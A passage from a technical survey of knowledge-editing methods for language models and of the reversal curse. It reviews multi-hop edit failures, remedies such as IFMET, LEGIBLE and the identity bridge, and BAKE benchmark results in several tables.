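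Edits to early layers have the same problem. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, studied GPT-J, where ROME by default edits layer 5 and MEMIT edits layers 3 to 8, counting from 0. After an edit that changes the capital of Spain from Madrid to Hartford, the model names Hartford as Spain's capital, but still answers "Madrid" when asked for the capital of the country where Pablo Picasso holds citizenship. At the last position of such prompts, information about the implicit subject peaked in layers 15 to 17 and information about the answer in layers 21 to 24. By the time the state there represents Spain, it has already passed through the edited layers, and the model does not run them on it again.

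Zhang and colleagues then altered the state at the last position so that it no longer favoured the implicit subject's name. Doing this in layers 17 to 19 made the right answer less probable, but suppressing an unrelated word did not. They conclude that the model looks up the second fact at the last position, in deeper MLP layers than it uses for a named subject. Their direct evidence about the MLP layers is weaker, because they altered each layer's output and then read the answer's probability from that same output.

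An edit to Spain can therefore affect the Picasso question only if it sits in a layer after the model has worked out "Spain" and its key resembles the vector that represents Spain at that point in the prompt. That vector may not closely resemble the key at the end of the written word "Spain", so the trigger strength may be low even in a late enough layer.

### MQuAKE

The *MQuAKE* benchmark (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) made the problem Thibodeau observed measurable. It uses chains of two to four Wikidata facts in which the object of one fact is the subject of the next, and GPT-J had to know each fact separately. Zhong and colleagues changed one or more facts in each chain and had ChatGPT write three questions about the whole chain. They counted the edited model as correct on a chain if it answered any of the three correctly.

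In one instance, two edits change the creator of WALL-E from Andrew Stanton to James Watt and move the headquarters of Watt's employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing. The answer to "In which city is the headquarters of the employer of WALL-E's creator located?" then changes from Emeryville, where Stanton's employer Pixar is based, to Beijing. The question names WALL-E, the subject of the first edit, but not the University of Glasgow, the subject of the second.

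The table gives percentages for GPT-J on 3,000 instances, edited one instance at a time. The unedited model is scored on the original answers.

| Editor | Edited facts, asked separately | Multi-step questions | Multi-step questions, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| MEND | 73.2 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

The last column shows scores with chain-of-thought prompts, which lead the model to write out its intermediate steps. When the model writes "WALL-E's creator is James Watt, who worked at the University of Glasgow", the missing name appears in the text, where it can trigger the edit. ROME's score more than doubles with these prompts. For the same setting, Zhang and colleagues list 18.1 per cent for ROME and 12.3 for MEMIT. The small differences from the table probably come from the test set, which Zhong and colleagues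 corrected in September 2024 because some instances contradicted one another.

These averages combine questions that name the edited subject with questions that only describe it. Zhang and colleagues separated the two for the editor PMET. After PMET edits, the model correctly answered 64.3 per cent of two-step questions when the edited fact was the first step, as in "The mayor of the capital city of Spain is", and 2.9 per cent when it was the second step, as in the Picasso question.

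More recent editors and models show the same split. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, used AlphaEdit to edit Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. The edited models correctly answered 58, 30 and 39 per cent of the two-step questions, respectively, when only the first step was edited, and 9, 6 and 12 per cent when only the second was.

Reasoning doesn't make these edits work either, even in a model designed to reason at length. In *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026) edited Qwen3-32B with AlphaEdit. On MQuAKE's edits, the model gave the new object for 97.6 per cent of direct questions when it answered at once, and for 35.5 per cent when it reasoned first. The score also fell, from 96.5 to 17.5 per cent, on realistic changes such as a company's new chief executive, so the model isn't merely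 rejecting absurd edits, such as one that makes Swedish the official language of Japan. These direct questions name the subject, so the long reasoning itself seems to bring back the old fact.

### Writing the fact a second time, in deeper layers

Zhang and colleagues propose an editor, IFMET, that writes each fact twice. It first edits the early layers with the usual prompt, "The capital city of Spain is", then edits deeper layers with a prompt that describes the subject, "The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is". To build the second prompt, the editor needs another fact whose answer is Spain, which it can get from Wikidata or from the model itself.

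They also removed one part of the method at a time, which tests both conditions for the edit to be read. The table gives percentages for GPT-J on a subset of MQuAKE.

| Version | Multi-step questions | Edited fact, asked directly |
|---|---|---|
| PMET, early layers only | 15.9 | 88.2 |
| IFMET | 28.4 | 99.6 |
| Deeper layers edited with the usual prompt | 17.7 | 100.0 |
| Descriptive prompt used on early layers | 15.1 | 99.6 |
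| No early edit with the usual prompt | 23.1 | 66.6 |

Editing deeper layers with the old key gains almost nothing, and so does editing early layers with a descriptive prompt. The gain comes only from changing both the layers and the key. The last row shows that a deep edit made from a description only partly works for questions that name Spain, so the model needs two entries for the same fact.

On all 3,000 instances, with reasoning, IFMET reached 31.0 per cent accuracy, compared with 17.0 for PMET. Where the edited fact was the last step, accuracy rose from 11.9 to 35.2 per cent, although the model still gave the old answer in 26.3 per cent of those cases. Zhang and colleagues took the facts for the descriptive prompts from MQuAKE, so some prompts may resemble the test questions. In ordinary use, an editor can't know how people will describe Spain. *ACE* (2025) applies the same idea to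 single neurons and finds that those representing the implicit subject activate the ones that supply the answer.

A simpler variant repeats the ROME edit at several layers. In *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) edited GPT-J at different layers and asked it two-step questions that it had to answer immediately. The last column gives the locality score on CounterFact.

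| Edited layers | First step edited | Second step edited | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3 | 3.9 | 76.3 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 65.6 |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 23.3 | 39.8 | 17.0 |

A single edit works best in an early layer when the question names the subject, and in a late layer when it only describes the subject. Later layers work less well for named subjects because the key at the end of the name changes more with the wording. The cosine similarity between the keys for the original and rephrased prompts fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to 0.50 at layer 25.

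Copying the edit into six layers raised the average over the two kinds of question from 16.1 to 31.6 per cent. He and colleagues present this as better reasoning with some loss of precision, but that loss undermines the gain. When the edited fact is the second step, the right answer is the new object, so a model that produces this object too readily will pass without identifying the subject. With six copies, the model ranked the new object above the true one for 83 per cent of neighbouring subjects. It also answered the unedited first step correctly only half the time, down from 74.9 per cent with one edit at layer 5, and its ordinary text became repetitive.

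### Training the model to use the new fact

Fine-tuning does not tie the change to one token of the subject's name. For each case, Shi trained a small set of additional weights, spread over all layers, on the new statement and six paraphrases. The fine-tuned models correctly answered 81 to 89 per cent of the questions whose answer is the new object, most of which describe the edited subject without naming it. Early-layer editors almost always fail these questions, so the failure comes from how they write a fact, not from changing weights in general.

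Again, part of this success may be spillover. The table gives percentages for Qwen2.5-7B. "Step after the edit" refers to questions such as "The capital of the country where gelato originated is", asked after an edit that moves gelato's origin to Portugal. These questions name the edited subject, gelato, but the new object, Portugal, becomes an implicit subject. The model stored the fact that Lisbon is Portugal's capital before the edit.

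| Editor | All two-step questions | Step after the edit | Same relation, other subjects | Unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 71 | 30 | 42 | 83 |
| CaKE | 75 | 27 | 39 | 82 |
| AlphaEdit | 19 | 53 | 98 | 99 |
| LEGIBLE | 83 | 71 | 66 | 92 |

Fine-tuning erased more than half of the facts that share the edited relation, while AlphaEdit kept nearly all of them. CaKE, a 2025 method that adds practice questions written by another language model, did no better on the step after the edit than plain fine-tuning did.

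Shi explains that the fine-tuned model answers "Rome" to the gelato question because its internal state at the end of "the country where gelato originated" still resembles its state for Italy. Training taught the model to produce the word "Portugal" but did not change how the middle layers represent this phrase, and the next step uses that representation. When Shi replaced the state at the end of the phrase with the one the unedited model has after reading the new object's name in a neutral sentence, accuracy on a fill-in version of these questions rose from between 21 and 28 per cent to about 55 per cent. Doing the same with an unrelated name gave at most 20 per cent. The model could still carry out the second step once it had the right subject.

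LEGIBLE, Shi's own editor, builds this correction into training. For a description of the new object, such as "the country of origin of gelato", it adds a penalty of

$$\frac{\|h - e\|^2}{\|e\|^2}$$

Here $h$ is the edited model's state at the end of the description in one chosen layer, and $e$ is the unedited model's state in the same layer after "This is about Portugal". The penalty shrinks as $h$ approaches $e$. A second term keeps the states for the same descriptions of three other subjects close to their original values. The chosen layer is the one by which the model has finished processing the description, which is layer 24 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B. LEGIBLE did better than the unedited model, which scored 54 per cent on the same chains with its original facts. It adds little on questions that end in the new object, because a fine-tuned model already answers most of them.

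Each LEGIBLE edit takes about 11 seconds on one large graphics processor when eight run together, several times longer than a ROME edit to GPT-2 XL, and the method still loses a third of the neighbouring facts. Shi mostly tested edits one case at a time. In one test, 20 facts about fictional people were written into Llama-3-8B together. The model edited with LEGIBLE then answered 49 per cent of two-step questions correctly, compared with 17 per cent after fine-tuning. With LEGIBLE, the figure rose to 67 per cent when the question named the implicit subject.

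Gao and colleagues train the model on questions that require the new fact as an intermediate step. They first put the fact into a short background story, such as a report that McDonald's has a new chief executive, the fictional Robert Sterling. The model then writes questions such as "What is the slogan of the company led by Robert Sterling?" A copy of the model with the story in its prompt answers them, and the model being edited learns to match those answers without the story. This example names the new object, Robert Sterling, and the model must find the subject, McDonald's, so the training data also include something close to reverse questions.

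Qwen3-32B, trained in this way on reasoning as well as answers, got 83.0 per cent of MQuAKE's multi-step questions right when it reasoned first. ROME scored 7.4, MEMIT 11.9 and AlphaEdit 14.2. A control trained by the same procedure on direct questions about each fact reached 60.8, so training on multi-step questions accounts for a good part of the gain. Gao and colleagues removed invalid edits and questions that the unedited model couldn't answer, so these scores can't be compared with the 2023 figures, but all the editors they tested faced the same questions.

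The form of the training data matters a good deal. Training on final answers alone gave a score of 89.0 without reasoning but only 43.6 with it. In one case the model recalled that Harry Kendall Thaw was married to Vishal Bhardwaj, labelled this fictional, and returned to what it had known before. Replacing the stories with bare statements also lowered the scores, because the copy of the model that supplied the answers often treated the fact as a temporary assumption made to please the user. The method needs a story and a set of questions for every fact, as well as a training run. Accuracy on neighbouring facts fell from 96.5 to 87.1 per cent after editing, and the model occasionally applied new facts where they did not belong.

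### Looking the edit up when the question arrives

The remaining approach keeps the edits in a list outside the model. MeLLo, which Zhong and colleagues introduced with MQuAKE, has the model split a question into simpler ones and answer them in turn. After each answer, a search program finds the stored edit closest to the simpler question, and the model checks whether its answer conflicts with that edit. If it does, the model uses the edited answer instead. For the Picasso question, the model would first produce "Spain", then generate a question about the capital of Spain. Because that question names Spain, the search would find the edit.

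With GPT-J, MeLLo answered 38.9 per cent of MQuAKE questions when it stored the edits of one instance at a time, close to the unedited model's 39.5. With the edits of all 3,000 instances stored, it answered 14.2 per cent, compared with 5.4 for MEMIT. GPT-3.5, a stronger model, fell from 52.1 to 30.9 per cent. On the benchmark's real changes, such as new heads of government, GPT-3.5 still answered 85.5 per cent with all 1,868 instances stored. The method needs no training and works on models whose weights are private. But every question takes several rounds of generation and search, and one missed edit or badly chosen smaller question can make the answer wrong.

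*Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (Simon and Ewetz, 2025) addresses the badly chosen questions. It reports that models often extract the right relations but put them in the wrong order. The paper's system, CHECK, labels the input and output of each relation as a person, a place or a thing. "Creator" leads from a thing to a person and "born in" from a person to a place, so "creator" must come first when finding the birthplace of the creator of Dragonball. If the labels do not match, CHECK rearranges the relations or asks the model again with more randomness. On average it was 22.8 per cent more accurate than earlier systems of this kind. People have to label the relations by hand, and the test can't detect a wrong order when both relations lead from one place to another.

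## Models trained on "A is B" that cannot answer "B is A"

The reversal curse arises in ordinary training, without any weight edits. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named it in *The Reversal Curse*. Their shorthand for it is that a model trained on "A is B" does not learn "B is A".

The shorthand can mislead, because swapping only the names in "Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother" produces a false statement. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) gives a stricter definition. The model is trained on a fact $ARB$, where $R$ is the relation between A and B. It is then given B and the inverse relation $R^{-1}$ and asked for A.

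### Invented celebrities

Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 make up names and descriptions, then paired them at random to create facts that could not have been in any model's training data. In 30 of the facts the name always came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". In another 30 the description came first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". They worded each fact in 30 ways without changing the order, fine-tuned GPT-3 on these sentences, and tested each fact with ten new prompts. The table gives the percentage of exact answers from the largest model, which has 175 billion weights.

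| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description first | 96.7 | 0.1 |

The score of 50.0 is low partly because the model had to reproduce a whole description word for word, which is harder than reproducing a name.

A model can learn something about the reverse fact and still give a wrong answer, so Berglund and colleagues also measured the probability of the correct name. Given the description of Daphne Barrington, the model assigned her name no higher a probability than a random name from the training data. They fine-tuned four sizes of GPT-3 three times each, and none of the 12 models showed a significant difference between the correct name and a random one.

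The training data included a third group of invented people whose facts appeared in both orders, which could have taught the model that such statements can be reversed. The researchers also varied the training settings, switched to Llama, and enlarged the dataset to 40,000 documents, but reverse accuracy stayed at chance level. In a separate experiment, Llama models trained on instructions of the form "answer this question with this answer" followed them more than 80 per cent of the time. When the instructions put the answer before the question, the models followed them less than 7 per cent of the time.

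The same models can reverse a fact when it appears in the prompt. Given three worked examples and a fact stated in one order, every size of GPT-3 reversed it in at least 96 per cent of cases. Training on a fact in one order, however, does not enable the models to recall it in the other.

### Tom Cruise and Mary Lee Pfeiffer

To test whether the same pattern appears with real facts, Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities. It named the right parent 79 per cent of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. They then asked GPT-4 to name a child of each of these parents. It named the celebrity in 33 per cent of cases, even though one right answer in ten attempts counted as a success. For instance, GPT-4 correctly named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son.

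Berglund and colleagues allowed ten attempts because many of these parents have other children GPT-4 could name. GPT-4 may also have learned to withhold information about private people, but Llama-1 models without such training showed the same gap. The larger uncertainty is that nobody outside OpenAI knows what text GPT-4 learned from. Berglund and colleagues suspect that most text about the family starts from the famous child, so the model rarely saw the mother's name before the son's. They call this evidence tentative. The experiment with invented people is a better test because they controlled the training text.

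### Which training texts affect an answer

Fine-tuning on a few thousand short sentences is quite unlike a language model's initial training. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues studied initial training in models of up to 52 billion weights. They used influence functions, which estimate how much the probability of a given answer would change if the training data contained one more copy of a particular text.

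For the sentence "The first President of the United States was George Washington", nearly all the most influential texts mentioned the office before the name. Grosse and colleagues then wrote texts about an invented country, the Republic of Astrobia, whose first president was Zorald Pfaff. Rewording these texts changed their influence little as long as the name came last, but putting the name first reduced it. Deleting everything about the presidency from the reversed texts reduced it no further, so the remaining influence came from the words "Zorald Pfaff" alone. Translation shows the same effect. One set of English sentences followed by their Mandarin translations had an influence of 0.116 on an English-to-Mandarin task. With the Mandarin first, the influence was 0.030, close to the 0.020 of the Mandarin text by itself.

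The proposed mechanism resembles the recall route in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. A model uses its lower layers to process a name it reads and its upper layers to work out a name it is about to produce. Training on "George Washington was the first President" would therefore change how the lower layers represent Washington and how the upper layers represent the office. Answering a question that names the office and asks for the man would require changing how the lower layers represent the office and how the upper layers represent Washington.

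Influence functions estimate the effect of only small changes near the model's final weights. Grosse and colleagues accept that a model might learn to reverse facts through larger changes that their method can't detect.

### A loss with no term for the reverse question

For a sentence that states A, then the relation $r$, then B, a left-to-right model learns by reducing

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(A) - \log p(r \mid A) - \log p(B \mid A, r)$$

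The reverse question requires a high $p(A \mid B, r^{-1})$, which no term in the loss rewards. In probability theory the two orders contain the same information, since $p(A)\,p(B \mid A) = p(B)\,p(A \mid B)$, but learning to compute one side of this equation does not teach a network to compute the other. Kitouni and colleagues (2024) call the general problem the factorization curse. Berglund and colleagues describe the training step as myopic because it adds information about B to the representation of A, which improves the current prediction, but does not add information about A to the representation of B, which would not.

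If this is right, a different training objective should change the outcome. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared Llama with GLM, which was trained to fill in blanks in text. On a reverse test, GLM scored about 80 per cent and Llama scored 0. The two models differ in other ways too, so changing the objective for Llama itself gives better evidence. BICO, a fine-tuning method that lets the model attend in both directions during training, raised Llama's score by about 70 points.

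Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, analyze a one-layer transformer in which every name is one token. A matrix $M$ scores each possible answer (its rows) for each name the model reads (its columns). Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" raises the entry in row Bob and column Alice, but the question "Who is Bob's wife?" depends on the entry in row Alice and column Bob. Ma and colleagues prove that after training on forward facts alone, this entry is no larger than the entries for all the other wives. The model therefore favors none of them, just as GPT-3 gave the right name no higher probability than a random one. Hanlin Zhu and colleagues (2024) had also traced the curse to an asymmetry in the weights.

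### Word order or the meaning of "father"

A model could also fail because it hasn't learned that "father of" and "son of" are inverses. Web text makes this hard to separate from the effect of word order, so Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on invented family facts. The training text gave each relationship both ways for some people, such as "A is the father of B" and "B is the son of A", but only one way for the people in the test.

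Suppose models are trained on the sentence "A is the father of B." The question "Who is the son of A?" requires the inverse relation but keeps the order, giving A and asking for B. The question "Who is the father of B?" uses the same relation but reverses the order. With suitable amounts of training, the models correctly answered more than 95 per cent of questions like the first, so they had learned what the relations mean. Their accuracy was far lower on questions like the second.

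Symmetric relations such as "friend", which have no separate inverse to learn, showed a similar gap. The gap almost vanished for people's jobs, where the training text included both "chef is the job of A" and "A's job is chef". A diffusion model trained on the same data also showed hardly any gap.

The failure to answer reverse questions seems to come from combining left-to-right training with text that states a fact in only one order. Zhu and colleagues attribute it to left-to-right decoding, but their models also decoded from left to right in the job test. Their study covers few relations in template sentences, and its one test on an already trained model did not include reverse questions.

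### Choosing an answer that the model cannot produce

Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, suspected that the model holds the reverse link but has trouble recalling it. They fine-tuned six chat models on Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities, then asked about each celebrity with an open question and a four-option multiple-choice question. The table shows the results for Llama-3 8B. The open score measures how many words of the right answer appear in the response. On multiple choice, guessing would score 25.

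| Order in training | Question | Open | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Name given, description wanted | 94.4 | 71.8 |
| Name first | Description given, name wanted | 2.7 | 78.3 |
| Description first | Name given, description wanted | 4.9 | 28.1 |
| Description first | Description given, name wanted | 86.1 | 31.4 |

When the training text gave the name before the description, the model could hardly ever produce the name from the description, but it usually picked the right name from a list. Lin and colleagues conclude that the model has learned that the name and the description belong together, and that only its backward recall is weak.

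A simpler explanation is that the options contain the names, so the model can look up each name in the direction it learned and pick the one that fits the description. It therefore doesn't need a link from description to name to succeed at multiple choice. Lin and colleagues' other results support this explanation. When they prompted the models to write down a relevant fact before choosing, the fact began with a name in 70 to 100 per cent of cases.

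It would also explain the last row, where the model can produce the name without help but can't pick it out of four options. The model starts from the names in the list, and it never learned to get from these names to descriptions. Llama-2 13B, for example, wrote that Xavier Pendleton had composed "Abyssal Melodies" and chose him, although the training text credited Uriah Hawthorne.

### One person, two representations

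Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, offer an explanation based on how models represent people and things. They first trained ordinary left-to-right transformers on facts in which every entity was a single symbol with its own vector. The training data included both directions of each fact for one group of entities but only one direction for another. The models then ranked the possible answers to the missing direction, with a mean reciprocal rank between 0.81 and 0.98. This score is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

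Then they gave each entity a two-token name, like a first name and a surname, with each token shared by ten entities. Reverse accuracy was 0.0 per cent, regardless of the number of layers.

Training still never required the models to predict A from B for the tested facts, so a left-to-right loss can't be the whole explanation for the failure. Seeing other facts in both directions evidently taught the models to reverse when entities were single symbols. Berglund and colleagues also included such examples, but for people with ordinary names, and the examples did not help.

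Wang and Sun see two obstacles. One is the mismatch that Grosse and colleagues describe, where the model represents an entity in one place when it reads the name and in another when it predicts it. The other is interference between similar names. Let $a$ and $b$ be the model's representations of two people, and let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be the activations in the MLP layer that produce them. A training step of size $\eta$ that involves both people changes $a$ by

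$$\Delta a = -\eta\,\|\alpha\|^2\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} \;-\; \eta\,\alpha^{\top}\beta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial b}$$

The first term changes $a$ in the direction that reduces the loss $L$. The second is spillover from $b$, which grows with the overlap between the two activations, much as an edit's effect on another name grows with the overlap between keys.

To test these ideas, they built a model that predicts the next entity's whole representation instead of its tokens. It answered reverse questions, but its accuracy fell as they added layers or let more entities share a token. Adding a memory layer, a very wide layer in which only a few rows respond to each name, recovered much of the loss. A memory layer didn't help a model that still predicted tokens, so the mismatch between reading and predicting is probably the greater obstacle. The design relies on knowing in advance where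 each entity is in the text and that each name belongs to one entity, so it can't simply replace ordinary training.

### Writing the training text in both orders

The direct remedy is to train on both orders, as Zhu and colleagues did for jobs, but for most facts nobody has written the reversed sentence. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, point out that this problem persists even with trillions of training tokens, because most facts are rare. Their method trains on every text twice, once as written and once backwards, but keeps the word order within chosen spans such as names. The sentence about Daphne Barrington would become "'A Journey Through Time' of director the is Daphne Barrington", which makes the model predict her name from the title.

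Golovneva and colleagues report that models trained this way did far better on reversal tasks than standard models given the same amount of computation. With the same original data, these models got twice as much training as the standard ones and also did better on standard tasks.

Adding questions and answers is less effective. Lin and colleagues added a second group of invented people to the facts that put the description first, using the same format, along with multiple-choice questions and answers about that group. The models did well on new questions about the second group but stayed close to chance on questions about the original group. Including written reasoning in the answers did not change this, nor did training for 20 passes through the data instead of three in a separate test. Lin and colleagues suggest that the best approach may be to rewrite the training documents so that names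 come first.

### The identity bridge

Ma and colleagues add sentences that are true of anyone and contain no information about who is married to whom. The simplest is "The name of Alice is Alice", which they call an identity bridge. Other researchers had introduced identity bridges for two-step questions.

A simplified case with one couple shows why such a sentence could matter. Let the rows of the matrix $M$ stand for the answers Alice and Bob, and the columns for the names that the model reads, in the same order. The forward fact requires a 1 in row Bob, column Alice. The identity sentences require a 1 in row Alice, column Alice and in row Bob, column Bob. No example determines the reverse entry $x$:

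$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & x \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

In this type of model, gradient descent favours the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values. For $x$ between 0 and 1, the norm is $\sqrt{4 + (1-x)^2}$. It falls from about 2.24 at $x = 0$ to 2 at $x = 1$, so training fills in the reverse link. Without the identity sentences, the two diagonal entries would be 0 and the norm would be $1 + |x|$, which is smallest at $x = 0$. The relation word then determines which member of the couple the model names, since "husband" raises the scores of all husbands and "wife" raises those of all wives.

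The proof assumes that the vectors for "husband" and "wife" are exact opposites, so the inverse relation is already built into the model. The proof also assumes fixed attention weights.

In a real model the simple sentences failed. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on 100 couples with randomly paired names, and "The name of Alice is Alice" left reverse accuracy at zero. They had to reword the training data as three kinds of question:

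- "The name of Alice's husband is?", with the answer Bob, repeated six times.
- "The wife of Alice's husband is?", with the answer Alice.
- "The name of Bob is?", with the answer Bob.

The phrase "Alice's husband" and the name "Bob" now both lead to the answer "Bob" when the question asks for a name. The model also learns that the wife of "Alice's husband" is Alice, and the shared answer lets it carry this over to Bob. Ma and colleagues compare this to a model that learns where two people live and what language one of them speaks, and then infers the other's language.

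With this data, the model correctly answered nearly 50 per cent of questions such as "The wife of Bob is?", compared with none after training on forward facts alone. Results for parents and children were about the same. Accuracy ranged from 12 to 55 per cent depending on the weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small. It was nearly 100 per cent when each name was a one-token number but only 10 per cent for three-token names, which fits Wang and Sun's account. Real names are often longer than three tokens. Early in training, the model also learned the shortcut of repeating the name in the question, so it answered that Bob's wife is Bob. The method also needs a separate set of extra sentences for each fact.

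### Two entries for one fact

A model that answers in both directions might hold one fact that it can read either way, or two separate facts. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) examined the internals of two kinds of model to find out which. They trained the first kind, which has attention in both directions, to fill in hidden words. They trained the second, which reads left to right, on texts that give a fact with some words hidden and then repeat it in full, and only the predictions in the full version counted towards training. Most facts in the training data appeared in both directions, and the test covered the rest. The table gives the percentage of reverse questions answered correctly.

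| Test set | Filling in hidden words | Left-to-right with a hidden copy | Either method, A never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts made of three symbols | 100 | 99.5 | 0 |
| Nonsense words | 60.2 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4 | 45.0 | 0 |

Ordinary next-token training scored close to zero on all three. The main result is in the last column. Reverse accuracy collapsed when training never hid A, the entity that comes first in the forward fact, which Coda-Forno and colleagues call the source. In that case, the model never had to work out A from B.

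A related test used models that fill in hidden words. If B appeared many times in training but was never hidden, the model could not produce it, even when asked the forward question.

Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the model's internal states when it answered a forward question and its reverse, and found them far apart. They also trained a simple classifier to tell, from the difference between two states, whether the second fact was the reverse of the first or a different fact. For the left-to-right model, the classifier could not distinguish the reverse of a fact from an unrelated fact. For the other model, it confused the reverse with other facts about the same entity. They conclude that both kinds of model probably store the two directions as separate entries.

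The classifier can detect only linear patterns, as they acknowledge, and they averaged the distances over just 20 facts. But if they are right, an editor that rewrites the forward entry will not change the reverse one, even in a model that answers both questions correctly.

The identity bridge is hard to reconcile with this result. In the left-to-right model, the version that never hid A still had to predict A in the full copy of the fact, but it could copy A from the preceding words. It learned nothing about the reverse. "The wife of Alice's husband is?" also contains its own answer, yet training on it produced reverse accuracy of nearly 50 per cent. The rewording may matter because the model has to process "Alice's husband", which stands for Bob, before it predicts "Alice". Neither group tested the other's data. The two agree on storage, since Ma and colleagues' matrix also has separate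 entries for the forward and reverse links.

### GPT-5 and Gemini 3

Much larger models show a smaller gap on real facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A direct question asks for the entity that comes later in the article's text, and a reverse question asks for the one that comes first. Before asking these questions, they checked whether a model could complete the original passage, and counted it as holding the fact if more than half its attempts were right. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 held 95 to 98 per cent of the facts.

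Without reasoning first, GPT-5 recalled 82.9 per cent of the facts it held when asked directly and 74 per cent when asked in reverse. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions. When GPT-5 could reason before answering, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2.

In multiple-choice form, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and for nine models they were easier. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have learned the association in both directions and fail only to recall it. This inference is too strong because, as with Lin and colleagues' results, a model can instead check each option in the forward direction. Reasoning may help in a similar way, by letting the model list candidates and check each one, although Calderon and colleagues think it mainly makes stored facts easier to recall.

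These scores don't show that larger models have learned to reverse a fact they saw in only one order. Wikipedia's facts also appear elsewhere on the web, often in both orders, and GPT-5 may simply have been trained on more of the reverse sentences than GPT-4.

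## Asking edited models the reverse question: the BAKE benchmark

GPT-5's training data may have included many facts in both orders, so its reverse answers are hard to interpret. Editing largely avoids this problem, because the researcher can pick a false statement the model is unlikely to have learned in training, install it in one order, and ask for it in the other. Xu and colleagues do this for thousands of facts in their benchmark BAKE (Bidirectional Assessment for Knowledge Editing). In their main example, the edit changes "Paris is the capital of France" to "Paris is the capital of England". The edited model should then complete "Paris is the capital of" with "England" and answer the reverse question, "What is the capital of England?", with "Paris", the only answer BAKE accepts.

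Ma, Gu and colleagues introduced the BAKE benchmark in *Untying the Reversal Curse via Bidirectional Language Model Editing* (2023). A second version, with Xu as first author, appeared in Transactions on Machine Learning Research in 2026 and adds newer models and editors.

### Open questions and yes/no questions

Each edit in BAKE combines two true Wikidata facts that share a relation. For example, (Paris, capital of, France) and (London, capital of, England) give the false fact (Paris, capital of, England). ChatGPT wrote sentence templates for each relation and its inverse. The inverse templates are used only for testing, so the editing method is never given the reverse sentence.

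They then filtered the edits separately for each model. An edit stayed in the test only if the unedited model answered the reverse question with "London" and did not already answer "Paris". Every unedited model therefore scores zero on the reverse questions.

Whether a reverse question has one right answer depends on the relation. A company can develop many products, but a product usually has one developer, so the reverse of "Apple developed iPhone" has one right answer. The reverse of "The Trial is written by Kafka" has several, because Kafka also wrote *The Castle*. Xu and colleagues sorted relations into four types by how many subjects and objects they link, and divided BAKE into two parts accordingly. The first part has 4,694 edits over 25 one-to-one or one-to-many relations, and tests each edit with an open question and a yes/no judgment, such as "Whether the capital of England is Paris?"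 The second part has 3,184 edits over 20 many-to-one or many-to-many relations, and tests them by judgment only.

### Reverse scores near zero

On Llama-3 8B, AlphaEdit succeeded on 98.45 per cent of the edited prompts. The same edited models gave the new answer to 0.88 per cent of the open reverse questions and answered "yes" to 30.24 per cent of the judgments. On GPT-J and Llama-2 7B, no editor apart from in-context editing exceeded 5 per cent on the open reverse questions. The table shows the 2026 results, in per cent, for Llama-2 7B on the part with both kinds of question.

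| Editor | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Neighbouring facts | Open reverse question | Yes/no judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 97.85 | 90.46 | 33.14 | 0.27 | 8.11 |
| MEND | 90.76 | 71.55 | 40.57 | 0.52 | 10.22 |
| MEMIT | 99.71 | 97.22 | 60.94 | 0.17 | 29.85 |
| ROME | 99.39 | 95.26 | 65.84 | 0.32 | 41.06 |
| RECT | 98.43 | 91.68 | 74.60 | 0.98 | 37.44 |
| AlphaEdit | 99.11 | 92.94 | 72.16 | 0.81 | 37.55 |
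| GRACE | 98.05 | 28.85 | 99.79 | 2.54 | 41.88 |
| WISE | 99.71 | 88.42 | 99.99 | 3.12 | 43.87 |
| IKE (in-context) | 96.34 | 90.89 | 86.56 | 45.79 | 76.45 |

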